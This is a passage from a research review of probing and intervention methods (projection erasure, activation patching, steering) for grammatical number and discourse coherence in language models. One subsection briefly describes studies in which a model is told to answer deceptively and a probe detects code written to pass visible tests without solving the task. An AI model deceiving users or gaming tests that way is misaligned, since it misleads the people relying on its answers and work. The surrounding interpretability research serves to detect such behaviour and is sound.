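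Schiffman measured how often a model preferred plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, where a score of 0.5 means no relationship. The score was at least 0.91 when only the one direction was kept, at most 0.25 when it was removed, and at most 0.10 when it was flipped. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it throughout a longer text produced errors such as "all men is created equal".

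These results show that the direction strongly affects verb choice, but it may represent a decision to produce a plural verb rather than the subject's number. The direction also affects verbs that Schiffman did not use to find it, such as "has" and "have", so it is not a code for "is" and "are" alone, but this is consistent with both explanations. Removing the direction left the models favouring the wrong verb, when one would expect no preference, so the rest of the state must have been pushing them towards that verb.

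The effects are smaller for individual units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they switched off the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 when they switched off random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma. Different kinds of agreement, such as those in "these books" and "the girl saw herself", shared more units with one another than with other grammatical patterns.

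Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked at smaller pieces of the hidden state using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a short list of active features. In Pythia-70M, more features marked plural nouns than affected the verb, so here too the model did not use some of the readable information for agreement.

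At the input to Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, almost all the features that affected verb choice were active for plural nouns, and only one was active for singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. A linear probe would not reveal this, because it can predict "singular" equally well from a singular feature or from the absence of a plural one.

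In Pythia-70M, adding one feature just before the main verb in sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees …" strongly promoted a plural verb. In unmodified sentences, however, the feature followed the number of "cat", not "dogs", so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree with its subject. A feature can therefore have the expected effect when a researcher adds it, even if the model does not normally use it to process that sentence.

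### The right verb by another route

In natural text, the activation along a direction found by a probe varies with the subject's number. But the direction can combine two parts. Activation along the first varies with number but has no effect, while activation along the second affects the verb but normally stays constant. The probe would then predict number from the first part, while an intervention along the whole direction would change the verb through the second.

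Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions succeed in this misleading way. They added artificial pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but an intervention could activate them by pushing a hidden state outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

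With most kinds of added pathway, a direction trained to change a model's choice between "he" and "she" worked mainly through that pathway in 81–100% of its successes. Measuring the altered state's distance from ordinary states did little to identify these cases. A better test kept neurons in later layers within the ranges they have on natural text with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

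In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. When Liu and Chen excluded the main number direction in Qwen2.5-7B and searched for another that would change the verb, about 30% of successful agreement interventions depended on such neurons. The test is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so a low percentage doesn't guarantee that an intervention worked through the model's normal mechanism.

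## Erasing what a probe finds

A subject is either singular or plural, so researchers can reverse its number and check whether the model changes the verb to match. Many other properties have no obvious opposite. A word can be any of a dozen parts of speech, for example, and a text can be incoherent in many ways. For these properties, researchers often delete the information a probe uses, run the rest of the model, and see whether its output gets worse. Lasri and colleagues applied this test to number in BERT.

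The test would work on the toy model from the first section, because a and b are independent and the state holds each only once. Real hidden states often violate both conditions.

### Projecting a direction out

Suppose a linear probe classifies texts by a direction w, scaled to length 1. The component of a hidden state h along w is the dot product h · w, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

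This operation is a projection. Since h′ · w = 0, the probe computes the same value for every text. For example, suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), a coherent text has the state (2, 1), and an incoherent one has the state (−1, −3). Their components along w are 2 and −3. Subtracting 2w from the first state and −3w from the second moves both to (0.8, −0.6), so the two states become identical. If they had also differed at right angles to w, that difference would have remained.

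A state with hundreds of numbers usually still contains some difference that a new probe can find. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore use iterative nullspace projection. They fit a probe, project out its direction, and repeat on the altered states until no linear probe beats a constant guess. With two labels, the method amounts to Hao and Linzen's formula with α set to 1. With more labels, each round can remove about one direction per label.

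Ravfogel and colleagues tested erasure on vectors for words with masculine or feminine associations. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly before the erasure and scored 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still scored 85.0%, so a model's later layers might also be able to use the information that remains.

### What BERT needs to predict a word

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this erasure into a test of use. They erased six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final hidden states and let the output layer predict each word. In their main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before any erasure. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

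| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine-grained part of speech (45) | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity (19) | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
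| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The last column is the random-direction control that Lasri and colleagues also used. Erasing any of the first four properties did more harm than the control, but the comparison means little for grammatical relations because that erasure removed 738 of the state's 768 dimensions.

Phrase boundaries show the clearest gap between what probes can decode and what BERT uses. Probes identify them far more accurately than a constant guess, which is right about 59% of the time, yet erasing them did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used them in earlier layers, or they may be incidental, like the letter *c* in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment.

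Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six data points only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant, and the properties differ greatly in how many directions the erasure removed.

A further control gave the output layer the correct label for each word and retrained it. Performance should recover if the erasure removed only that label. It did for five properties, but accuracy reached only 73.78% after grammatical relations were erased, so that erasure had also destroyed other information.

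The errors provide some of the best evidence. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, erasing the coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%. On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech leaves few candidates for a missing conjunction but thousands for a missing noun. BERT also started to replace "and" with words like "rotate". Erasing coherence should have a similarly specific effect, changing predictions that depend on the earlier story, such as "apple" after "again", and leaving most others unchanged.

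Erasing information did not always do the most harm at the layer where a probe was most accurate. With masked words, probes predicted the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. A coherence study that erased information only at the layer where its probe was most accurate could miss an earlier layer where the model uses that information.

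### Removing fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In their version of iterative projection, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the probe's directions for two of the three, so the drop in accuracy gave no evidence that BERT used those two properties.

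They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes the direction from the average state of each label to the average of all the others. LEACE, a formula from *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest linear change that stops linear probes from doing better than a constant guess. Both removed just 41, 45 and 12 directions. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.12% before erasure:

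| Erased property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE | Random directions (as many as mean projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 | 79.49 | 86.82 | 93.98 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.60 | 65.39 | 70.96 | 93.85 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 86.87 | 90.18 | 94.05 |

With these methods, erasing any of the three properties did more harm than erasing random directions. But erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 under iterative projection, so most of the 85-point loss came from other information that iterative projection had also removed. Fine-grained part of speech replaced grammatical relations as the most harmful property to erase.

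For a property with two labels, such as coherent and incoherent, mean projection removes only one direction, the difference between the two average states. Removing it makes the averages equal, so no linear probe fitted with the standard loss can beat a constant guess on the texts used to compute them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single mean projection blocked linear gender probes about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection.

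### Removing repetition along with coherence

Even a precise erasure method also deletes whatever correlates with the property in the texts used to fit it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (c, r), where c is +1 if the text is coherent and −1 if not, and r is +1 if the critical word has occurred before and −1 if not. The model's surprisal at that word depends only on r.

In the researcher's texts, coherence and repetition always go together, so the only states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The linear probe that separates them by the widest margin gives both numbers equal weight, with w = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out w moves every state to (0, 0). This also erases repetition, so the model's surprisal changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses coherence. Mean projection and LEACE would remove the same direction and lead to the same mistake.

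Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen under much weaker conditions. Even if one set of numbers predicts the property perfectly by itself, a probe trained for the widest margin will also put weight on a correlated set. The correlation only needs to hold among the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because those determine the margin.

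To test the problem in practice, they needed classifiers that did not use the erased property. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions between sentences and held the presence of negation words such as "never" constant in training, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done with tense. They then used iterative projection to remove negation from the model's states, which should have made no difference.

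When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing. In two similar experiments on tweets, it fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the erased properties.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the erasure targeted sentence length, which agreed with the right answer in 80% of the examples. After about seven rounds, when accuracy began to drop, the projection had mixed information about length with information about number words, and changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

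The controls in *Amnesic Probing* offer little protection against mistaking the effect of removing a correlated property, such as repetition, for the effect of removing coherence. Removing random directions measures general damage, but it isn't especially likely to remove the correlated property. Giving the correct coherence label to a retrained output layer can hide the error, because the layer can use the label to predict repetition when the two usually agree.

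A better remedy is to break the correlation before fitting the eraser. For the Dutch stories about Megan, this means using only the apple–pear and pear–apple versions and varying the order of the fruit. Ravfogel and colleagues took a related precaution by fitting each probe only to examples with the same label on the main task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within groups that share a task label.

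### Leaving a copy behind

Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose a state holds the same property twice, h = (y, y), where y is +1 or −1. A probe may happen to read only the first number, so w = (1, 0) and the projection gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second number. The effect on the model's answers depends on which numbers it reads:

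| The answer depends on | After deleting the first number | After deleting both |
|---|---|---|
| the first number | chance | chance |
| the second number | unchanged | chance |
| the sign of their sum | unchanged | chance |
| neither | unchanged | unchanged |

Deleting the first number cannot distinguish a model that uses the other copy from one that doesn't use y at all. *Refit the Probe*, the source of this example, adds that a large drop doesn't show that the model has lost access to y, because the state still contains it. The paper concludes that deleting one direction doesn't test necessity in either case. A large drop can still be evidence of use, as in the top row, where the model used the first copy even though another was available.

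The study tested this on small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, which, like recurrent networks, update a running state. The models learned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, to combine rearrangements of three objects, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. The study then deleted one probe direction from the models' internal states and fitted a new probe to the altered states. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original probe's.

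On the first two tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 0 to 4.9%, though an appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for two types of model on the odd-or-even task, which is inconsistent with this range. Iterative projection, which removed up to 100 of 128 directions, reduced accuracy above chance by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The information that had looked almost irrelevant when one direction was deleted was therefore in directions the models depended on.

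But many of these larger erasures were incomplete too. In one type of recurrent network, a new probe still distinguished odd from even with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, although the network had lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. So the network depended on the deleted directions, but deleting them had not removed all the information. In one Mamba model, by contrast, linear probes fell to chance after 23 deletions but the model still solved the task, perhaps because it encoded the answer non-linearly.

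The bracket task also shows that the effects of large erasures are hard to interpret, because removing 100 random directions eliminated more than half of some models' above-chance accuracy. The comparison was clearer when 32 directions were removed. The transformer lost 83% with the probe's directions and 4% with random ones.

In two larger models, removing up to 256 of 768 directions reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 71% (Pythia-160M) and 89% (Mamba-130M), compared with 1–2% for random directions. The results varied widely between training runs, and only 4 of 16 erasures across both tasks reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

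The choice of direction matters as well as the number of directions deleted. In the state (y, y), the difference between the two class averages lies along (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that one direction removes both copies of y. A researcher studying coherence should therefore compare deleting the probe's own direction with deleting the difference between the averages (mean projection), and refit a probe after each.

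There are too few one-person Dutch stories for such a check to be conclusive. Each hidden state in a medium-sized GPT-2 has 1,024 numbers, so a refitted probe might fail only because it had too few texts to find the remaining copy of the information.

### How complete an erasure is

Canby and colleagues, whose results for methods that reverse a subject's number appeared in the last section, also tested methods that erase it. They let an independent probe, trained on unmodified states, read BERT's state after the erasure. If p is the probability this probe gives to "plural", then

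completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

A perfect erasure leaves the probe at 50% and scores 1. In BERT's final layer, iterative projection scored 0.33, which means the independent probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average. The erasure preserved information about the other noun fairly well (0.78), but its combined score was 0.46, compared with 0.83 for the linear reversal method from the last section, which used the same probe directions.

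Canby and colleagues suggest an explanation for this difference. A plural subject is an ordinary alternative to a singular one, but no English sentence corresponds to a state with the subject's number erased. The independent probe wasn't trained on such states, so its confident answer may partly be a reaction to unfamiliar input. BERT's later layers weren't trained on them either, so a drop in accuracy after an erasure may also reflect unfamiliar input.

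A refitted probe tests whether the information can still be decoded from the altered states. The later layers of a frozen model cannot adapt to those states, so in this respect they are more like an independent probe, which is not refitted either. For example, if a state stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the model uses only the first number, then after that number is deleted a refitted probe can still recover y from the second, but the model cannot.

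Matched pairs of stories make reversal a natural alternative to erasing coherence information. Each incoherent story has a coherent counterpart, so a researcher can move the incoherent story's hidden state towards its counterpart's, rather than towards a state that no text would produce.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the parts of a probe's direction that affect the output from those that don't. The autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of features:

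h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d is a feature's direction and f is how active it is, which is zero for most features in any given text. A linear probe's score is then approximately f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …, so we can calculate each feature's contribution.

Tiwari and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, |w · d|, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

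They then removed features by subtracting f · d from the state. The table shows how many answers changed and how much the probe's own score shifted:

| What they removed | Changed answers (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
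| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the strongest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the best-aligned features shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. The size of the deletion does not explain this, since the best-aligned features made up more of the hidden state (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%). The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

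Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the probe had found something the model used, although the study's title could suggest otherwise. Tiwari and colleagues also got their most effective set of 16 features from the probe, once they took into account how active each feature was. But the probe's weights alone did not identify the influential features. Likewise, in a coherence probe, a large weight on a feature that seems to track contradictions would not be evidence that the feature affects the model's judgment.

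Among 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features may represent truth, but removing features that simply favour the answer "True" would have a similar effect.

A coherence experiment would have the same problem if it asked a model whether a story makes sense and counted changed answers. Removing a general preference for "yes" would lower the ratings of coherent and incoherent stories alike. Researchers should instead measure the difference in ratings within each matched pair. If the model uses a feature to judge coherence, removing it should shrink that difference. (Tiwari and colleagues report 100% "coherence" after their interventions, but they mean only that the model still answered "True" or "False".)

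The autoencoder also has to preserve the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues applied the same analysis to a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's signal, and removing features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original states. If an autoencoder lost most of a coherence signal, removing its features would have little effect even if the model relied heavily on coherence.

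## Interventions on discourse information

Researchers who study links between sentences usually replace or shift activations rather than delete directions, which can remove too much or too little. In activation patching, they run a model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the output moves towards that of the first run. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden state.

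### Swapping the connective

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used patching to study rhetorical relations in GPT-2. The prompts in each pair give the start of a text and the same two possible endings, and differ only in the connective. For example, the right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so", but "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". The original texts came from annotated corpora, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the endings for the swapped connectives.

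Miao and Kan wanted to know which connections between attention heads and MLPs carry the effect of the connective. For a connection e, the effect of patching is

g(e) = L(swapped text, with e copied from the original run) − L(swapped text),

where L is the score of the original ending minus the score of the other one. GPT-2 medium has roughly 100,000 such connections, and measuring each effect takes a separate run. Miao and Kan therefore estimated the effects from gradients:

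g(e) ≈ (z_original − z_swapped) · ∇L.

z is the activation sent along the connection, and ∇L is how fast L changes as that activation changes. If a connection carries 0.2 in the swapped run and 0.7 in the original run, and L rises by 3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass estimate the effect of every connection at once, which was about 1,000 times faster. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation, so the researchers then tested the highest-ranked connections by copying the activations.

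They call such a set of connections a circuit and measure its faithfulness as L after patching divided by L on the original text. On average, the model favoured the right ending by 7.07 on original texts and 6.59 on swapped ones. A circuit therefore scores 100% if patching moves L from about −6.6 to 7.1, and 90% if L reaches about 6.4.

On average across 13 relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model, were enough to reach 90%, where 100% is full recovery. Random sets of that size achieved almost nothing. A circuit for a different task, completing "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", levelled off at about 50%. The scale starts at roughly −93%, so 50% is about three-quarters of the way to full recovery. Much of the effect may therefore run through connections that are not specific to discourse.

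The circuits also come from a model fine-tuned on the task. After learning the answer format from a next-sentence task, GPT-2 medium chose the right ending only 46% of the time on original texts and 58% on swapped ones. Fine-tuning on half of the newspaper data raised both figures to 80%. Some of the connections may therefore function as they do only because of the fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model might also have learned shortcuts. Miao and Kan's instructions to GPT-4o-mini encouraged negation or contrast in endings for connectives like "but", so the fine-tuned model could match "but" with a negated ending and ignore Bob's hunger. In the newspaper data, "and" never introduces a rewritten ending, so the model could learn to pick the journalist's own words whenever it sees "and". Accuracy for that relation was above 90%, which Miao and Kan attribute to "and" being the default way to continue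 a text. Removing the first sentence from the prompts would show how much of the accuracy depends on linking that sentence to the ending.

### Transfer and linguistic features

Circuits found in newspaper text also worked on other corpora. With about 200 connections, they performed almost as well as circuits found in those corpora, even when a corpus used a different theory of rhetorical relations. They transferred least well to chat messages from players of the board game Catan, where faithfulness was only 50% with 100 connections. Some of these messages began with interjections like "yay!!!!!" or left out the subject, which is rare in newspapers.

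Within the newspaper data, any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, but the size of the overlap did not predict how well one relation's circuit worked for another (r = −0.007). The narrow range of overlaps may partly explain this. Between corpora, the correlation was positive (r = 0.44 for one pair).

Miao and Kan also found circuits for five linguistic features by having the model complete short phrases. For modality, the model had to continue "To stay healthy and fit, you" with "should". The discourse circuits shared the most connections with the modality circuit and the fewest with the one for coreference, which links words that refer to the same person or thing. Coreference mattered relatively more for relations in which the second sentence expands on the first. The connections found only in the discourse circuits were absent from the lower layers and mostly ran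 from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20, out of 24.

This suggests that the model builds discourse relations from simpler features, but shared connections are weak evidence of a shared function. If overlap between two discourse circuits doesn't predict whether one can replace the other, overlap with the modality circuit doesn't show that the model uses modality to choose an ending. Patching only the shared connections would test whether it does.

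### When the connective is not enough

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, avoided fine-tuning by using larger models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and a simpler output, in which the model fills a gap with "able" or "unable". If the first clause says that someone studied hard, the person was "able" to pass after *so* and "unable" to pass after *yet*. Other sentences reverse the pattern, as in "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team". The answer therefore depends on both the connective and the first clause. Without any examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

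Copying activations at "so" or "yet" in early and middle layers could reverse Llama's answer, but copying them in later layers could not. At the last position in the prompt, copying a layer's whole output started to reverse the answer at around layer 15 of 32. Information about the relation therefore seems to move from the connective to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, as information about grammatical number moved from the noun to the verb in BERT.

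Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained linear probes on each attention head to predict "able" or "unable". At the connective, the probes on two heads in layer 3 were almost perfect. At the last position, the probes on most heads after layer 11 did well, and several in layers 13 and 14 were close to perfect. Probing and patching point to similar layers, but the patching replaced whole activations, which contain much more than the direction a probe uses. If the training sentences for a probe all had positive first clauses, a probe at the connective could succeed just by detecting the word "so".

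### Who stands in which relation to what

Many judgments of coherence depend on keeping track of people and facts. To notice that the manager can't eat an apple "again", a model has to know which person ate which fruit. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied this kind of record in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. A typical text introduces three people and connects each to four cities, such as where they were born and where they live. Part of one text amounts to this grid:

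| | 1. Born in | 2. Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| 2. Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Each city has two index numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, assigned in the order the text introduces them. Berlin is (2, 2). Dai and colleagues predicted both numbers from the hidden state at each city in layer 15. They used partial least squares, a linear regression that looks for the few directions in the hidden state that vary most closely with the numbers. Two to five directions were enough for nearly perfect predictions. When they plotted the states along the top two directions, the cities formed a grid, with one axis for people and one for relations.

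Such a probe might only measure how far into the text a city appears. To check, Dai and colleagues changed the order of the cities for the second and third person but kept the index numbers. Directions fitted on the original texts still explained about 80% of the variation in the index numbers, so position in the text can't be the whole explanation.

They then changed the hidden states along the same directions. A question such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" never names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the example. If the example is Sean and Phoenix, the answer is Austin. To move the relation from 1 to 2, they averaged the difference between states with those index numbers in the fitted subspace and added it to the state at "Phoenix":

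h′ = h + αWᵀs,

where W projects a state onto the fitted directions, s is the average difference and α sets the strength. The model should now answer as if the example were about where Sean lives, and the answer should be Berlin.

In all five domains tested, including jobs, family members and countries, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose. Shifting the person's index at "Jose" had the corresponding effect. In another experiment, pushing the states at the city names further along the fitted directions steadily lowered accuracy, while pushing them in random directions had little or no effect.

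General damage to the model can't explain this result, just as it can't explain Hao and Linzen's reversals, because the intervention pushes the model towards the particular wrong answer that the grid predicts. However, the researchers tuned the strength α by a search and used artificial texts. On real documents, the regression predicted the index numbers better when a document resembled those in the training set. The indices were also harder to define for real documents, since the researchers had to take them from the order of annotated facts.

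A further test shows that a model can record a relation and still fail to use it. The text states where a nurse and a CEO live, then that the person in the CEO's country is female. When the text went against the stereotype in this way, Dai and colleagues decoded the right job from the hidden state at "female" in the model Tulu 2 13B 94% of the time. In an earlier study by Feng and colleagues, the same model was right only about 56% of the time when asked directly for the person's gender. When the text fitted the stereotype, decoding was 95% accurate and the model's answers were almost always right. The model's answers often seem to have followed the stereotype rather than the text.

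### Longer lists

Three people are easier to keep track of than twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists by copying the hidden state at the end of one question into another. In the receiving text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The answer after copying shows what the state contained:

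| If the copied state points to | Answer |
|---|---|
| the second place in the list | jam |
| whatever Ann loves | ale |
| the word "pie" | pie |

When the list had 20 groups of items, position mostly determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring positions, and the model relied more on the other two kinds of pointer. A formula combining all three kinds matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

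Dai and colleagues' grid also depends on the order in which a text introduces people, so it may explain less in a story with many characters. Shifting a person's index in such a story might have little effect because the model can find the answer by name.

### Events that have not happened yet

Coherence also constrains what can come next. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked whether hidden states contain information about later events in a story. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model picked out 23,355 main events and labelled each with one or more kinds of change, which could be in a character's mind, in a relationship or social position, or in the outside world. In a sample of the stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the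 events.

At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. For comparison, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on vectors that a separate embedding model computed from the text so far. The table shows average precision for the next event, which is high when the probe ranks events with a label above those without it:

| Model | Hidden states | Better of the two main text predictors | Constant guess |
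|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 |

The probes beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, but they beat both text predictors only for the next event. Most of the longer-range success may come from the subject of the story. For example, a story about two feuding brothers makes further social events likely, and any good summary of the text would reflect that. Even the advantage for the next event is relative to these particular text vectors, and a stronger text predictor might eliminate it.

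#### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues then took the direction of the probe for social events and added it to OLMo's hidden state at every step, from the end of the prompt to the end of the story. They wrote 100 stories for each condition. The strength is in standard deviations of the states' normal variation along that direction, and the other figures are the average percentage of events with a social label:

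| Strength | No steering | Towards social | Away from social | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.5 | 56.6 | 15.1 | 32.9 |
| 32 | 41.0 | 67.1 | 8.3 | 33.2 |

At strength 16, the increase was 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 21.9) and the decrease was 24.4 points (19.8 to 28.9). The random direction also reduced social events, but the probe's direction both raised and lowered their percentage. The experiment used only one random direction, so it gives little idea of how much the effects of such directions vary.

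Below strength 16, the direction did not reliably move the percentage both up and down, and a state 16 standard deviations from the average is far outside what the model normally produces. As in Liu and Chen's experiments, such a large push may work through a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary text. The result shows that the direction can influence the story, but it is weak evidence that OLMo uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

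The effect was not specific to social events either. Steering towards social events at strength 32 reduced events in characters' minds by 16 points and events in the outside world by 24, although the labels can overlap. Of the 100 stories steered this way, 5 became incoherent or went off task, 8 were badly repetitive and 7 contained no main events. These groups may overlap.

In Gemma, the probe for the next social event was about as accurate as in OLMo (0.673 against 0.679), but steering failed. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced social events, and 22 of 30 stories degenerated in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other. At higher strengths, every story degenerated. With only two models and one procedure, we can't tell whether Gemma uses the information differently or the intervention was poorly suited to it.

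Jung and colleagues are cautious about calling any of this planning. A hidden state may predict a later event because the model computed something for the current word that also happens to be informative about what comes later. Steering the whole story can't show that the state at the end of one event determines the next, because the added direction also acts while the model writes the next event. To test whether the earlier state has this effect, they propose tracing the information over time and changing it at particular points.

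### From decoding to use

The studies differ in whether a probe found the target, whether the researchers changed what the probe had read, and how closely the output relates to coherence:

| Study | Did a probe find the target? | Did the intervention change what the probe read? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kan | No, gradients did | No probe | Choice of the ending that fits the connective |
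| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Probes and patching used separately | Only as part of whole activations | "Able" or "unable" |
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Answers about people, places and things |
| Jung and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Share of social events in a new story |

Miao and Kan test the model's choice between endings, which is the output closest to coherence because the wrong ending makes the text incoherent. They show that certain connections in a fine-tuned GPT-2 affect this choice, but not that a probe could decode anything from those connections. The Dutch study likewise doesn't show that a probe could decode anything from what it ablates. Bhattacharyya and Wein decode from and intervene on the same layers, but they don't show that both methods involve the same information.

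Dai and colleagues come closest to showing that a model uses the information a probe decodes. They decoded who stands in which relation to what, then changed the same few directions, and the answer scores changed as their account predicts. But a model can answer a question such as where Jose lives without assessing whether a text makes sense. Jung and colleagues also changed the direction their probe had found for social events, but a story can contain many social events and still be incoherent.

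A researcher could apply Dai and colleagues' method to the Dutch stories in which a manager and an assistant eat fruit. They would find the directions in GEITje's activations that encode who ate what, then shift the activations along those directions to reassign the earlier apple from the assistant to the manager. If this lowered the surprisal of "apple" after "the manager again ate an", and a random shift of the same size did not, it would suggest that the decodable information affects a response that depends on coherence.
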